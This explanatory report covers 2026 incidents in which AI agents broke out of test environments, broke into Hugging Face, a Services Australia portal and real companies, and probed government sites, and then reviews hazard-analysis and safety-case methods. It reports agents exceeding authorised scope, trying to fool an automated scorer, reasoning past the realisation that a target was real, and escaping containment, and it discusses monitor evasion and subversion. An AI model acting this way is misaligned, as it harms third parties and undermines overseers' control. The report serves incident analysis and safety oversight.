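Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and took no payment from the company for the assessment. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned fixes were adequate, the three things a risk manager would most want an outsider to check.

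OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the findings, although the investigators say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

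The investigation was still useful, partly because it offered a different explanation for the agents' behavior. OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If so, hiding the answers more carefully would not remove the incentive to attack.

METR wants future investigations to go further. Under the proposal described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outsiders would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for the kind of access and editorial independence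 that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, where the airline does not choose the board's questions.

### Late notice in Australia

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September.

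OpenAI told the government about the break-in by emailing an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and described it as a "security vulnerability". Staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The government is responsible for some of that delay. But OpenAI knew it was telling a government about a break-in by its own agent, and it could easily have phoned a senior official.

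Anthropic was slow in a less serious case, when one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), which is hostile to the company, gives the dates and reports that the police called the delay unacceptable. The table compares these cases with the Hugging Face case and three break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

| Incident | From activity to discovery by the developer | From discovery to notice |
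|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | 3 days |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | 9 days |

A deadline for giving notice would have helped most in the Medicare case. European data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours after it learns of a personal data breach to tell the regulator. If OpenAI had applied the same limit from 12 August, Services Australia would have learned 26 days earlier that OpenAI knew of a way into a government server the agency was responsible for. In the other cases, the developer took much longer to discover the activity than to report it, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a deadline.

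OpenAI's reason for waiting had some merit, since a company reviewing billions of runs will want to understand a case before it alarms a government. But the owner of a server can start looking for a flaw before anyone has the full story. OpenAI has said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, which also lists other Australian services that OpenAI's agents had probed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jason Kwon accepted at an October hearing that early, partial notice is better. Australia is now considering making such notice mandatory.

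### One contractor, several developers

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

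All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra. Meta and Google have also named tests involving Irregular. In Anthropic's tests, the model was told it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one scenario, in which its engineers had invented a company for models to attack. The company's name matched a real website, and Irregular's usual check for such overlaps missed it. Several customers used the scenario, so one mistake caused incidents at more than one AI developer. Insurers face the same problem when many of their customers depend on one model.

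Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of them. Testing the internet connection before the first run would have revealed the problem immediately, and Anthropic lists this test among the checks that could have prevented the incidents. The washing-machine firm does the same sort of check when it tests a new supplier's boards before fitting them.

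Ordinary supplier management would have required a few more steps. The contract would specify whether each test needs internet access, the developer would check that setting for itself, and the contractor would have to tell every customer promptly when it found a fault in a shared test. Time pressure makes such steps easy to skip, and Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

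Irregular has promised to document each test more clearly and to check invented names repeatedly. Anthropic now requires contractors to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought Anthropic's total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same contractor.

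Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, told The Record that Irregular's account was "full of excuses". The Record also suggests Irregular may contradict itself by calling manual review insufficient while promising more of it. That criticism is weak because Irregular says people need to read the logs and need better tools to find what matters in them.

The models also contributed to the harm. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic rightly warns against reading a trend into three cases. Models can guess wrongly about whether they are in a test, so containment has to work whatever they believe. In these incidents, closing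 the internet connection would have been enough.

METR is also examining these incidents. That work is separate from its November report on how quickly Anthropic's research is advancing, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

### Pauses and a shelved release

Both companies stopped work once they understood what had happened. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found suspicious transcripts. OpenAI shut down all training and use of the research model by 25 July.

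In September, OpenAI paused training again, this time for its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) instead connects the pause to a research model that escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, and reports that the kill switch failed.

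The dates support TechSpot's explanation. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. So the pause seems to have started on the day of the escape, a much faster response than in July. The failed kill switch is a more ordinary problem, which factories try to prevent by testing their emergency stops regularly.

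OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. That condition was loose, and OpenAI itself decided when it was met. But the company prepared more carefully for this restart than for the one in July. It had teams of agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents found several ways to escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI then fixed those weaknesses.

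Outsiders have confirmed less than OpenAI claims. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

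Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This may be the best evidence that OpenAI's process can work, since the company acted on a test result before any customer used the model. The report doesn't establish who made the decision or whether a written rule required it.

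### What would have caught the failures

| Failure | What would probably have caught it | Type of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines left online, and a real company's name in a scenario | Supplier checks before each run | Established practice |
| Restart on 7 July, two days after a serious compromise | A near-miss investigation and formal approval to restart | Established practice |
| Late notice to Australia | A deadline and a list of official contacts | Established practice |
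| Training that rewarded agents for getting round limits | Review of the model's reasoning during training | AI-specific |
| Agents cooperating across separate tests | Research on how training to collaborate carries over to new settings | AI-specific |
| Containment too weak for a test with safeguards switched off | A rule to replace any protection removed for a test, plus a good estimate of what the agents could do | Both |
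| Impossible tasks in the hacking test | Quality control of the test, plus an understanding of how persistent agents respond to such tasks | Both |

Preventing some of these failures, such as weak containment, would have required both enterprise risk management and AI safety. An engineer who disables the door lock to test a washing machine first puts a barrier round it, and an AI developer that switches off safeguards to measure what a model can do should do the same. OpenAI did have a barrier, but to know how strong to make it, someone had to judge what hundreds of cooperating agents could achieve, and the company had no past losses to learn from.

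Some of the warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Hacking tests set off security alerts, and Irregular says existing tools flag much of what models legitimately do during these tests. If OpenAI's responders saw 500 alerts a year like the one on 27 June and one of them preceded a breach, stopping for every alert would have meant 499 unnecessary stops. OpenAI has not published the real number, so it is hard to say whether the advice to continue that day was unreasonable.

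The restart on 7 July is easier to judge. Responders already knew that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, which was reason enough to investigate for longer even if Hugging Face had never been harmed.

Even specialists did not foresee the whole attack. One of the outside investigators titled her essay on Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A risk manager could not fairly be expected to have written "700 agents organise an attack on another company" in a risk register. But a more general entry, such as "agents get out of the test environment", would have been enough to justify an alarm and a person with authority to stop the test.

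The public record is also a poor sample. Companies rarely publish the attempts that their controls stopped, so outsiders can't calculate how often those controls work. A developer that searches harder will also find more incidents to report. Anthropic found its first three test incidents only because it reviewed 141,006 old runs, and a competitor that never looked would have none to report.

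## Which established methods can find and trace the risks of frontier AI?

When OpenAI restarted its hacking test on 7 July, its staff knew how the agents had taken control of an internal service but not why. Engineers in older industries have methods for looking for such causes before an accident. Koessler and Schuett reviewed these methods in 2023 to see which ones advanced AI developers could use.

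They began with IEC 31010, an international standard that describes risk assessment techniques, then searched guidelines and textbooks from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 techniques, though the standard already contained most of the popular ones. They dropped techniques that apply only to business losses or don't account for rare disasters, along with most methods for checking hardware. They also dropped all methods for keeping staff reliable at routine tasks, because no routine mistake by an AI company's employee seemed likely to cause a catastrophe.

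That last judgement now looks out of date. Koessler and Schuett said companies should reconsider the methods for routine tasks if employees had to oversee a dangerous AI system, and the hardware methods if one AI system had to keep another in check. Both conditions now hold at OpenAI, where AI monitors flag misconduct and on-call staff decide how to respond. Since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators have studied how people cope with many alarms at once, and AI developers could probably learn from them.

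Ten techniques remained after the selection. Three of them trace how harm comes about or how controls fail: the fishbone diagram, the bow tie and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The table lists the other seven.

| Technique | What the company does | Koessler and Schuett's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Combines a few driving forces into possible futures and looks for risks in each | Recommended |
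| Typologies and taxonomies | Sorts known risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draws how events affect one another | Recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collects experts' anonymous forecasts, shares the reasons, and lets the experts revise | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how each event would change the chances of the others | Encouraged |
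| Checklists | Gives staff standard questions to answer before routine decisions | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | Ranks risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

The strong recommendation for matrices is hard to accept because a matrix can easily rank risks in the wrong order. Koessler and Schuett do suggest a variant that replaces likelihood with vulnerability (how weak the defences are) for risks whose likelihood nobody can estimate.

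They advise companies to run model evaluations and to use several techniques on the same problem, since each technique has blind spots. They also want companies to start this work before training, as did 94% of the experts in the survey they cite.

### An agent that pays too much

The washing-machine firm's agent may refund up to £50 on a complaint without asking anyone. A customer whose machine flooded her kitchen demands £400. The agent sends her eight payments of £50 and closes the complaint, although nobody authorised it to pay £400.

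A real agent has surprised its developer in a similar way. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model it was using internally had taken unwanted actions that pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

The firm needs to know what made it possible to split £400 into eight payments and what would have stopped it. A list of dangerous capabilities, such as those in the companies' safety frameworks, wouldn't help much, because splitting a payment takes no skill at hacking or biology.

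### The fishbone diagram

Analysts use a fishbone diagram to work backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. The event is the head of the fish, and the bones are categories of cause such as equipment, people, methods and management. For each category, the analysts keep asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. In Koessler and Schuett's aviation example, the event is a failed tyre. One cause is mismatched tyres, which may result from replacing one old tyre with a newer version.

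The firm puts "agent refunds more than £50 without approval" at the head. Under equipment, the analysts find that the payment system checks each payment but not the total for a complaint. The programmers built it for human clerks, who would have asked a supervisor before paying anyone twice. Under management, they find that the firm rates the agent by how many complaints it closes in one conversation. Under people, they find that the supervisor who used to read a sample of refunds moved to a new job when the firm introduced the agent.

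These causes all lie outside the model, so testing the model alone would not have found them. Koessler and Schuett suggest similar questions for a developer about to test a model. Are there moments when nobody is watching, such as a shift change? Could the model persuade a researcher not to shut it down?

If the analysts leave out a category, the diagram hides every cause that belongs in it. The diagram also can't show feedback loops. Suppose customers learn that the agent pays large claims and tell their friends. The agent then closes more complaints, its rating rises, and the managers give it more work. The analysts could write each event on a bone, but they couldn't show how one leads to the next.

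### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree also starts with the unwanted event, but it adds logic to show which combinations of causes are enough. Under an "or" gate, any one cause will do. Under an "and" gate, every cause must be present. The agent can overpay in two ways:

- it splits the refund, **and** the payment system ignores the total; **or**
- it finds an administrator's password, **and** the payment system accepts that password from an agent.

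Engineers call each of these pairs a minimal cut set, a combination of failures just sufficient to cause the event. The firm can block both routes by fixing one item in each pair, for example by capping the total per complaint and tying the agent to its own account. Training the agent never to evade a limit would block both routes at once, but that would be much harder for the firm to verify than a cap.

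"And" gates can make a system look safer than it is. If the firm adds a second AI model to approve refunds, the tree shows two barriers that must both fail before the money leaves. But if both run on the same underlying model, an excuse that gets past one will probably get past the other.

An event tree starts from the unwanted event and works forwards, branching at each safeguard.

| Alarm sounds? | Someone responds? | Off switch works? | How long the overpayments continue |
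|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Minutes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Until an engineer cuts the agent's connection |
| Yes | No | – | Until staff return on Monday |
| No | – | – | Until the accountants close the month's books |

The same misbehaviour could therefore cost the firm £400 or many thousands of pounds, depending on safeguards that have little to do with the model's abilities. Engineers usually also estimate the probability of each branch, which is much harder when the system is new.

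Neither tree is among Koessler and Schuett's ten techniques. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used both in 2017 to analyse how a superintelligent AI might take over, but Koessler and Schuett thought the trees alone might be too simple for catastrophic risks. In these trees, each event either happens or doesn't, and causes lead to effects in a straight line. The table has no row, for example, for an off switch that stops the agent but leaves its last fifty payments waiting at the bank.

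### The bow tie

A bow tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. It is roughly a fault tree joined to an event tree. Its main purpose is to show the controls that should prevent the event, on the left, and limit the damage, on the right. More detailed versions also show what could weaken each control, such as having nobody on duty at weekends to answer an alarm.

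In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, the event is a model copying itself during or just after training. It might do so because it has access to extra hardware or persuades someone to give it access. Preventive controls include keeping the machines off the network and requiring more than one person to approve access. If the model does copy itself, the off switch may not stop some copies, and staff may not know whether they have found them all. Automatic detection of copies and an incident response plan would help with these consequences.

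The diagram makes it easy to see when defences are concentrated on one side. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had put a lot of effort into the left side by building an isolated test environment. It had much less on the right, since staff had no clear instruction to stop the test if the isolation failed. In November, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and said that it now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion in June by drawing a bow tie, in perhaps a day.

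However, the diagram doesn't show how controls affect one another. Suppose the washing-machine firm caps the total refund and sends every larger request to a supervisor. If she gets 300 requests a day, she may start approving them without reading them, and the new control will have weakened an old one. Koessler and Schuett add that a bow tie often only records what staff already know, and that a finished diagram could help an attacker.

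### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA is a more elaborate method for complex systems, especially those that contain software. It assumes that accidents can come from interactions between parts as well as from broken parts. In the firm's case, arguably nothing broke. The payment system correctly enforced its £50 limit per payment, and the supervisor's dashboard accurately showed that no payment exceeded it.

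The analysts first define the system, limiting it to things the firm has some control over. They then list losses, hazards and constraints. Here the loss is money paid out wrongly. The hazard is a state that could lead to the loss, such as an agent spending money when nobody knows the total. The constraint is the opposite condition, that someone or something must know the total before the money leaves.

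Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The supervisor controls the agent through instructions and an off switch, and monitors it on the dashboard. The agent controls payments and gets feedback from the bank's confirmations.

The analysts then ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA covers four possibilities, shown here for the supervisor's power to suspend the agent's payments.

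| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| She doesn't take it | The dashboard shows only single payments, so she sees no reason to suspend the agent |
| She takes it in the wrong circumstances | She suspends the agent halfway through a batch, and it pays half the customers twice when it restarts |
| She takes it at the wrong time | She suspends the agent after the bank has sent the money |
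| She ends it too soon, or keeps it up too long | She restores access once the programmers fix the limit, before anyone asks why the agent evaded it |

The last row closely resembles OpenAI's restart on 7 July.

Finally, the analysts look for causes, which often include a controller's mistaken picture of what it controls. In an aircraft, the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, which can mislead two automatic braking controllers at once. In the firm, the supervisor never sees totals, so she believes the agent is keeping to its limit. The cheapest fix may be to add a column of totals to her dashboard, which analysts would be unlikely to think of from a list of the model's capabilities.

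Koessler and Schuett sketch the same analysis for a company about to train a powerful model. Their hazards include a model that avoids shutdown, gains internet access or collaborates with other models. Three years later, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and collaborated across tests that were supposed to be separate. A long list of hazards will usually include a few that come true, so this hardly counts as a prediction. But a developer that had carried out the whole analysis would have had to ask what stopped agents in different tests from communicating, and how staff would find out if they did.

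STPA takes a lot of time to learn and apply, and it has no standard procedure. Its inventors claim that it finds more causes than other methods, but others think it may just find different ones. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise companies to start with a bow tie and use STPA for complicated issues. They expect STPA to be more useful for controlling an AI system than for aligning it, which means getting it to do what its developer intends. STPA also covers only what happens inside the system, so the analysis could easily miss a competitor's launch that makes everyone hurry.

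### What happened when people tried these methods on AI

Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of established hazard analysis on frontier AI as "comparatively limited". Most of the early work that Koessler and Schuett cite applied one technique to one problem. For example, Kilian and colleagues used cross-impact analysis in 2023 to produce four groups of possible futures, from slow progress under national protectionism to fast progress led by a non-Western country. They found each group brought different risks.

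In 2023, Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues published interviews with 30 people who work on machine learning in industry. The researchers asked about STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, which goes through a product part by part and lists how each could fail and what would follow. They concluded that both methods could give companies a suitable structure for assessing social and ethical risks, but that the industry's fast pace would make them hard to adopt. The answers were mostly first reactions, so they are better evidence of whether companies would use the methods than of how well the methods work.

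In a second study that year, Rismani's group applied both methods to text-to-image systems. They examined how developers prepare the data and connect the image model to other models, and how people use the product. They found hazards in the interactions between models, between the product and its users, and between development teams. This supports looking beyond the model, though the group did not test whether fixing those hazards made anyone safer.

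There is less work on frontier models. Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument in 2025 and found that it could identify causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. The same year, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed methods for finding and analysing AI risks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these methods were adapted from nuclear power and aviation.

These studies show that people can apply the methods to AI and identify plausible hazards with them. A harder test would be to give two teams the same AI product, train only one in STPA, and compare how many of the next year's failures each team had foreseen.

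### When nobody understands the parts

The main objection to borrowing these methods is that they assume engineers understand a system's parts and how they interact. A brake's maker knows most of the few ways it can fail, but nobody can list the ways a language model's billions of numerical settings might combine to produce a bad action. The model's successor may also fail in new ways.

The objection is right about the inside of the model. In a fault tree, the branch "agent decides to evade the limit" would have little below it, because analysts couldn't break that decision into smaller failures. Interpretability research may eventually add some branches, but for now analysts have to treat the decision as something that might happen for any reason.

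System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can be used even when an agent's reasoning is opaque. Analysts treat the agent as a controller that might take any action its connections allow, and identify which of those actions would be unsafe. They don't need to know why an agent would pay a customer eight times, only to notice that it could and that nobody would see the total. STPA has always included people, such as supervisors, whose minds are also opaque to analysts.

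That answers much of the objection, but STPA still assumes that analysts can draw the connections. OpenAI's agents improvised a message board, which added connections that nobody had planned. A persuasive model might also change how the people in the diagram behave. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a researcher who secretly comes to believe that a model is conscious and gives it internet access to free it. Analysts can allow for such cases once they think of them, but no method can guarantee that they will think of them.

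STPA can also show that a barrier is necessary without showing that it will hold. If the washing-machine firm concludes that its agent must never get an administrator's password, someone still has to find out how good the agent is at finding passwords. That requires capability testing, which AI developers do but traditional hazard analysts never needed.

### Safety cases

Hazard analysis produces long lists of things that could go wrong. A safety case uses this analysis to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy, and the argument has to be "defensible" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

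Under the safety case approach, an operator has to argue that its system is safe, instead of waiting for an inspector to find a fault. The practice developed in British nuclear licensing after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. It reached offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. A public inquiry recommended that each operator make a safety case for its own installation, and the government required this from 1992. Rules for railways followed in 1994. There is disagreement about how well the approach has worked.

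A safety case has a main claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The washing-machine firm's main claim might be that, for the next six months, its agent won't refund more than £50 on a complaint unless a person approves. The firm could support this claim with three smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system blocks totals above £50 | 10,000 test requests, including split payments | What if a customer opens two complaints? |
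| The agent can't use anyone else's account | A weekly search for stray passwords | What happens between searches? |
| Staff can stop the agent within 15 minutes | Twelve unannounced drills, some at weekends | Would it stop as readily in the middle of a task? |

The argument is that the first two claims close the routes the firm knows about, and the third limits the damage from any it has missed. This depends on the firm having searched properly for other routes, and a fishbone diagram or an STPA study can serve as evidence of that search. It also assumes that the vendor won't replace the model during the six months. A safety case should state that assumption so that everyone knows when the case has expired.

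*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that frontier developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and offers safety cases as one way to do this. It takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A developer therefore has to set a risk tolerance before it can finish its safety case, and SaferAI found no complete risk tolerance in the twelve frameworks it scored.

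### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, so the proposal does not strictly require one.

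Many of the guidelines respond to the summer's failures. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends that developers avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and that people as well as agents check the training data. It also recommends using versions of the model from the training run itself to attack the sandbox and look for gaps, storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor raises a serious alert.

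In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz lists the proposal's main headings, which include written dissents, an account of the remaining risk, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and some of the technical staff to the approvers, so that the power to veto a run isn't concentrated at one level of management. He also wants attempted misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Airlines treat near misses in much the same way, and adopting this rule would be an easy improvement.

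His larger doubt is whether completing every item would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about "the enumeration pattern", presumably meaning that a developer can address every risk on its list and still be caught out by one it didn't list. Nuclear and offshore operators face that problem too, but a sufficiently advanced AI, unlike their installations, might search for the missing risk.

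The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how employees and customers later use the model. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It added that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear who has to agree before a model moves on.

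On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for outside assessments meant to complement its safety cases, Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

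Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

This is close to the structure of a safety case, and it makes the dependencies easier to see. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record in internal use is weak evidence if monitors would have missed an attempt. The second claim is weak if the models can recognise a test. Apollo should therefore establish whether subversion is detectable before giving much weight to the lack of known cases.

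## Can anyone estimate the likelihood of a harm that has never happened?

Suppose Apollo runs 1,000 tests on one of OpenAI's models and finds no subversion. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If people used the model a million times a day, there could be up to 3,000 failures a day.

The 0.3% comes from a statistical rule of thumb that after n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A model that failed 0.3% of the time would pass all 1,000 tests about one time in twenty. But a model that failed 0.1% of the time would pass them all about 37% of the time, so a clean record is weak evidence that the rate is zero.

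Very low failure rates matter most when a single failure is a disaster. US aviation rules, which Campos and colleagues offer as a model for AI, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a catastrophe to demonstrate that by test flights alone, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

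### When tests differ from use

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. If Apollo's 1,000 tests were 20 questions asked 50 times each, and the model answered each question much the same way every time, Apollo would have closer to 20 independent trials. The upper bound would then be about 15%.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If one conversation in 100,000 involves someone determined to misuse the model, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of including none of them. At a million conversations a day, there would be about ten such conversations every day. Testers can imitate these users and measure how often their own attempts succeed, but they still have to guess how many real users will try.

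If a model can recognise tests, even a correct bound applies only to its behaviour in tests. Each new model also starts with no clean trials. An estimate of risk needs other probabilities that no test of a model can provide, such as the chance that a would-be attacker obtains the right materials.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem, since they can't run thousands of reactors and count the meltdowns. In probabilistic risk assessment, they break a rare accident into more common events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophe this way.

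In an example with invented numbers, a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the backup pump fails to start one time in 100, and the staff fail to cope without it one time in ten. Multiplying these gives one accident in a million years. Nobody has seen the whole accident, but operators have records of broken pipes and faulty pumps, and they can test their staff in a simulator.

The multiplication works only if each probability takes account of the steps before it. If an earthquake breaks the pipe, it may well disable the pump too. In the extreme case where the pump always fails when the pipe breaks, the accident happens once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often.

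Jackson and colleagues think this method fits AI poorly without significant changes, because it assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. AI also has few records comparable to those from decades of pump failures.

Misuse is a more promising subject for estimation than a model's own misbehaviour, because some of the steps leading to harm are familiar. Criminals broke into company networks long before they had AI models to help them, and security specialists have studied how they do it.

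### A cyberattack model with invented numbers

In this made-up example, criminals attack a group of companies 50 times a year and succeed 2% of the time. Each successful attack costs $20 million. An AI model then makes attacks easier to launch and more likely to work.

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 2% | 5% | 10% |
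| Successful attacks per year | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $80 million | $160 million |

AI raises the expected loss from $20 million to $80 million a year. If the chance of success is 10% instead of 5%, the expected loss with AI doubles to $160 million. Changing that one estimate adds $80 million a year, more than the $60 million that AI added in the middle column.

A real attack has several steps, which makes the total even more sensitive. A five-step attack succeeds about 5% of the time if each step has a 55% chance of success (0.55⁵), and about 10% of the time if each step has a 63% chance. Two experts could therefore differ by only eight percentage points on each step, which most people would call close agreement, and one would predict twice the losses of the other.

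Analysts usually handle this with ranges. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, calculates the total loss, and repeats the process thousands of times. The result might be "probably between $30 million and $300 million". That is less satisfying than a single figure of $80 million, but it better reflects what the analysts know.

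The ranges can still mislead if analysts treat the factors as unrelated. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Analysts could estimate the correlation between each pair of factors, but ten factors make 45 pairs, so most current risk models treat the factors as independent.

### Asking experts

Records are missing for many of these factors, so researchers ask experts to estimate them. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for doing this with less bias than an ordinary meeting. One common version, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), is a modified form of the Delphi technique. The experts discuss one another's answers, mainly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and then revise their own. They don't have to agree, because the organisers combine the final answers mathematically.

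SaferAI piloted this procedure on one step of a cyberattack (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). In the scenario, criminals have got into a large US company's systems with a targeted email and now need to create and install working malware. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%.

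Seven cybersecurity experts looked at five hacking exercises from Cybench, a public test. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each exercise, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that exercise were the hardest one their AI model could solve.

The experts' estimates implied a chance of 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. The second range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. One group thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solved the hard exercises would help them a lot. The other thought the exercises were neat, isolated puzzles, while real malware has to work in a messy environment.

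Murray and colleagues sensibly conclude that more exercises of the same kind would not settle this disagreement. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI. The workshop was small, and the experts had only 15 minutes per exercise. The organisers later excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. Another expert's estimate for the easiest exercise fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion, which shows how much a first answer can depend on how someone reads the question.

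### Nine scenarios, mostly estimated by an AI model

SaferAI's next attempt was much larger. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. They set a baseline without AI, using published data and expert review, then estimated how each factor would change as AI models solved harder exercises.

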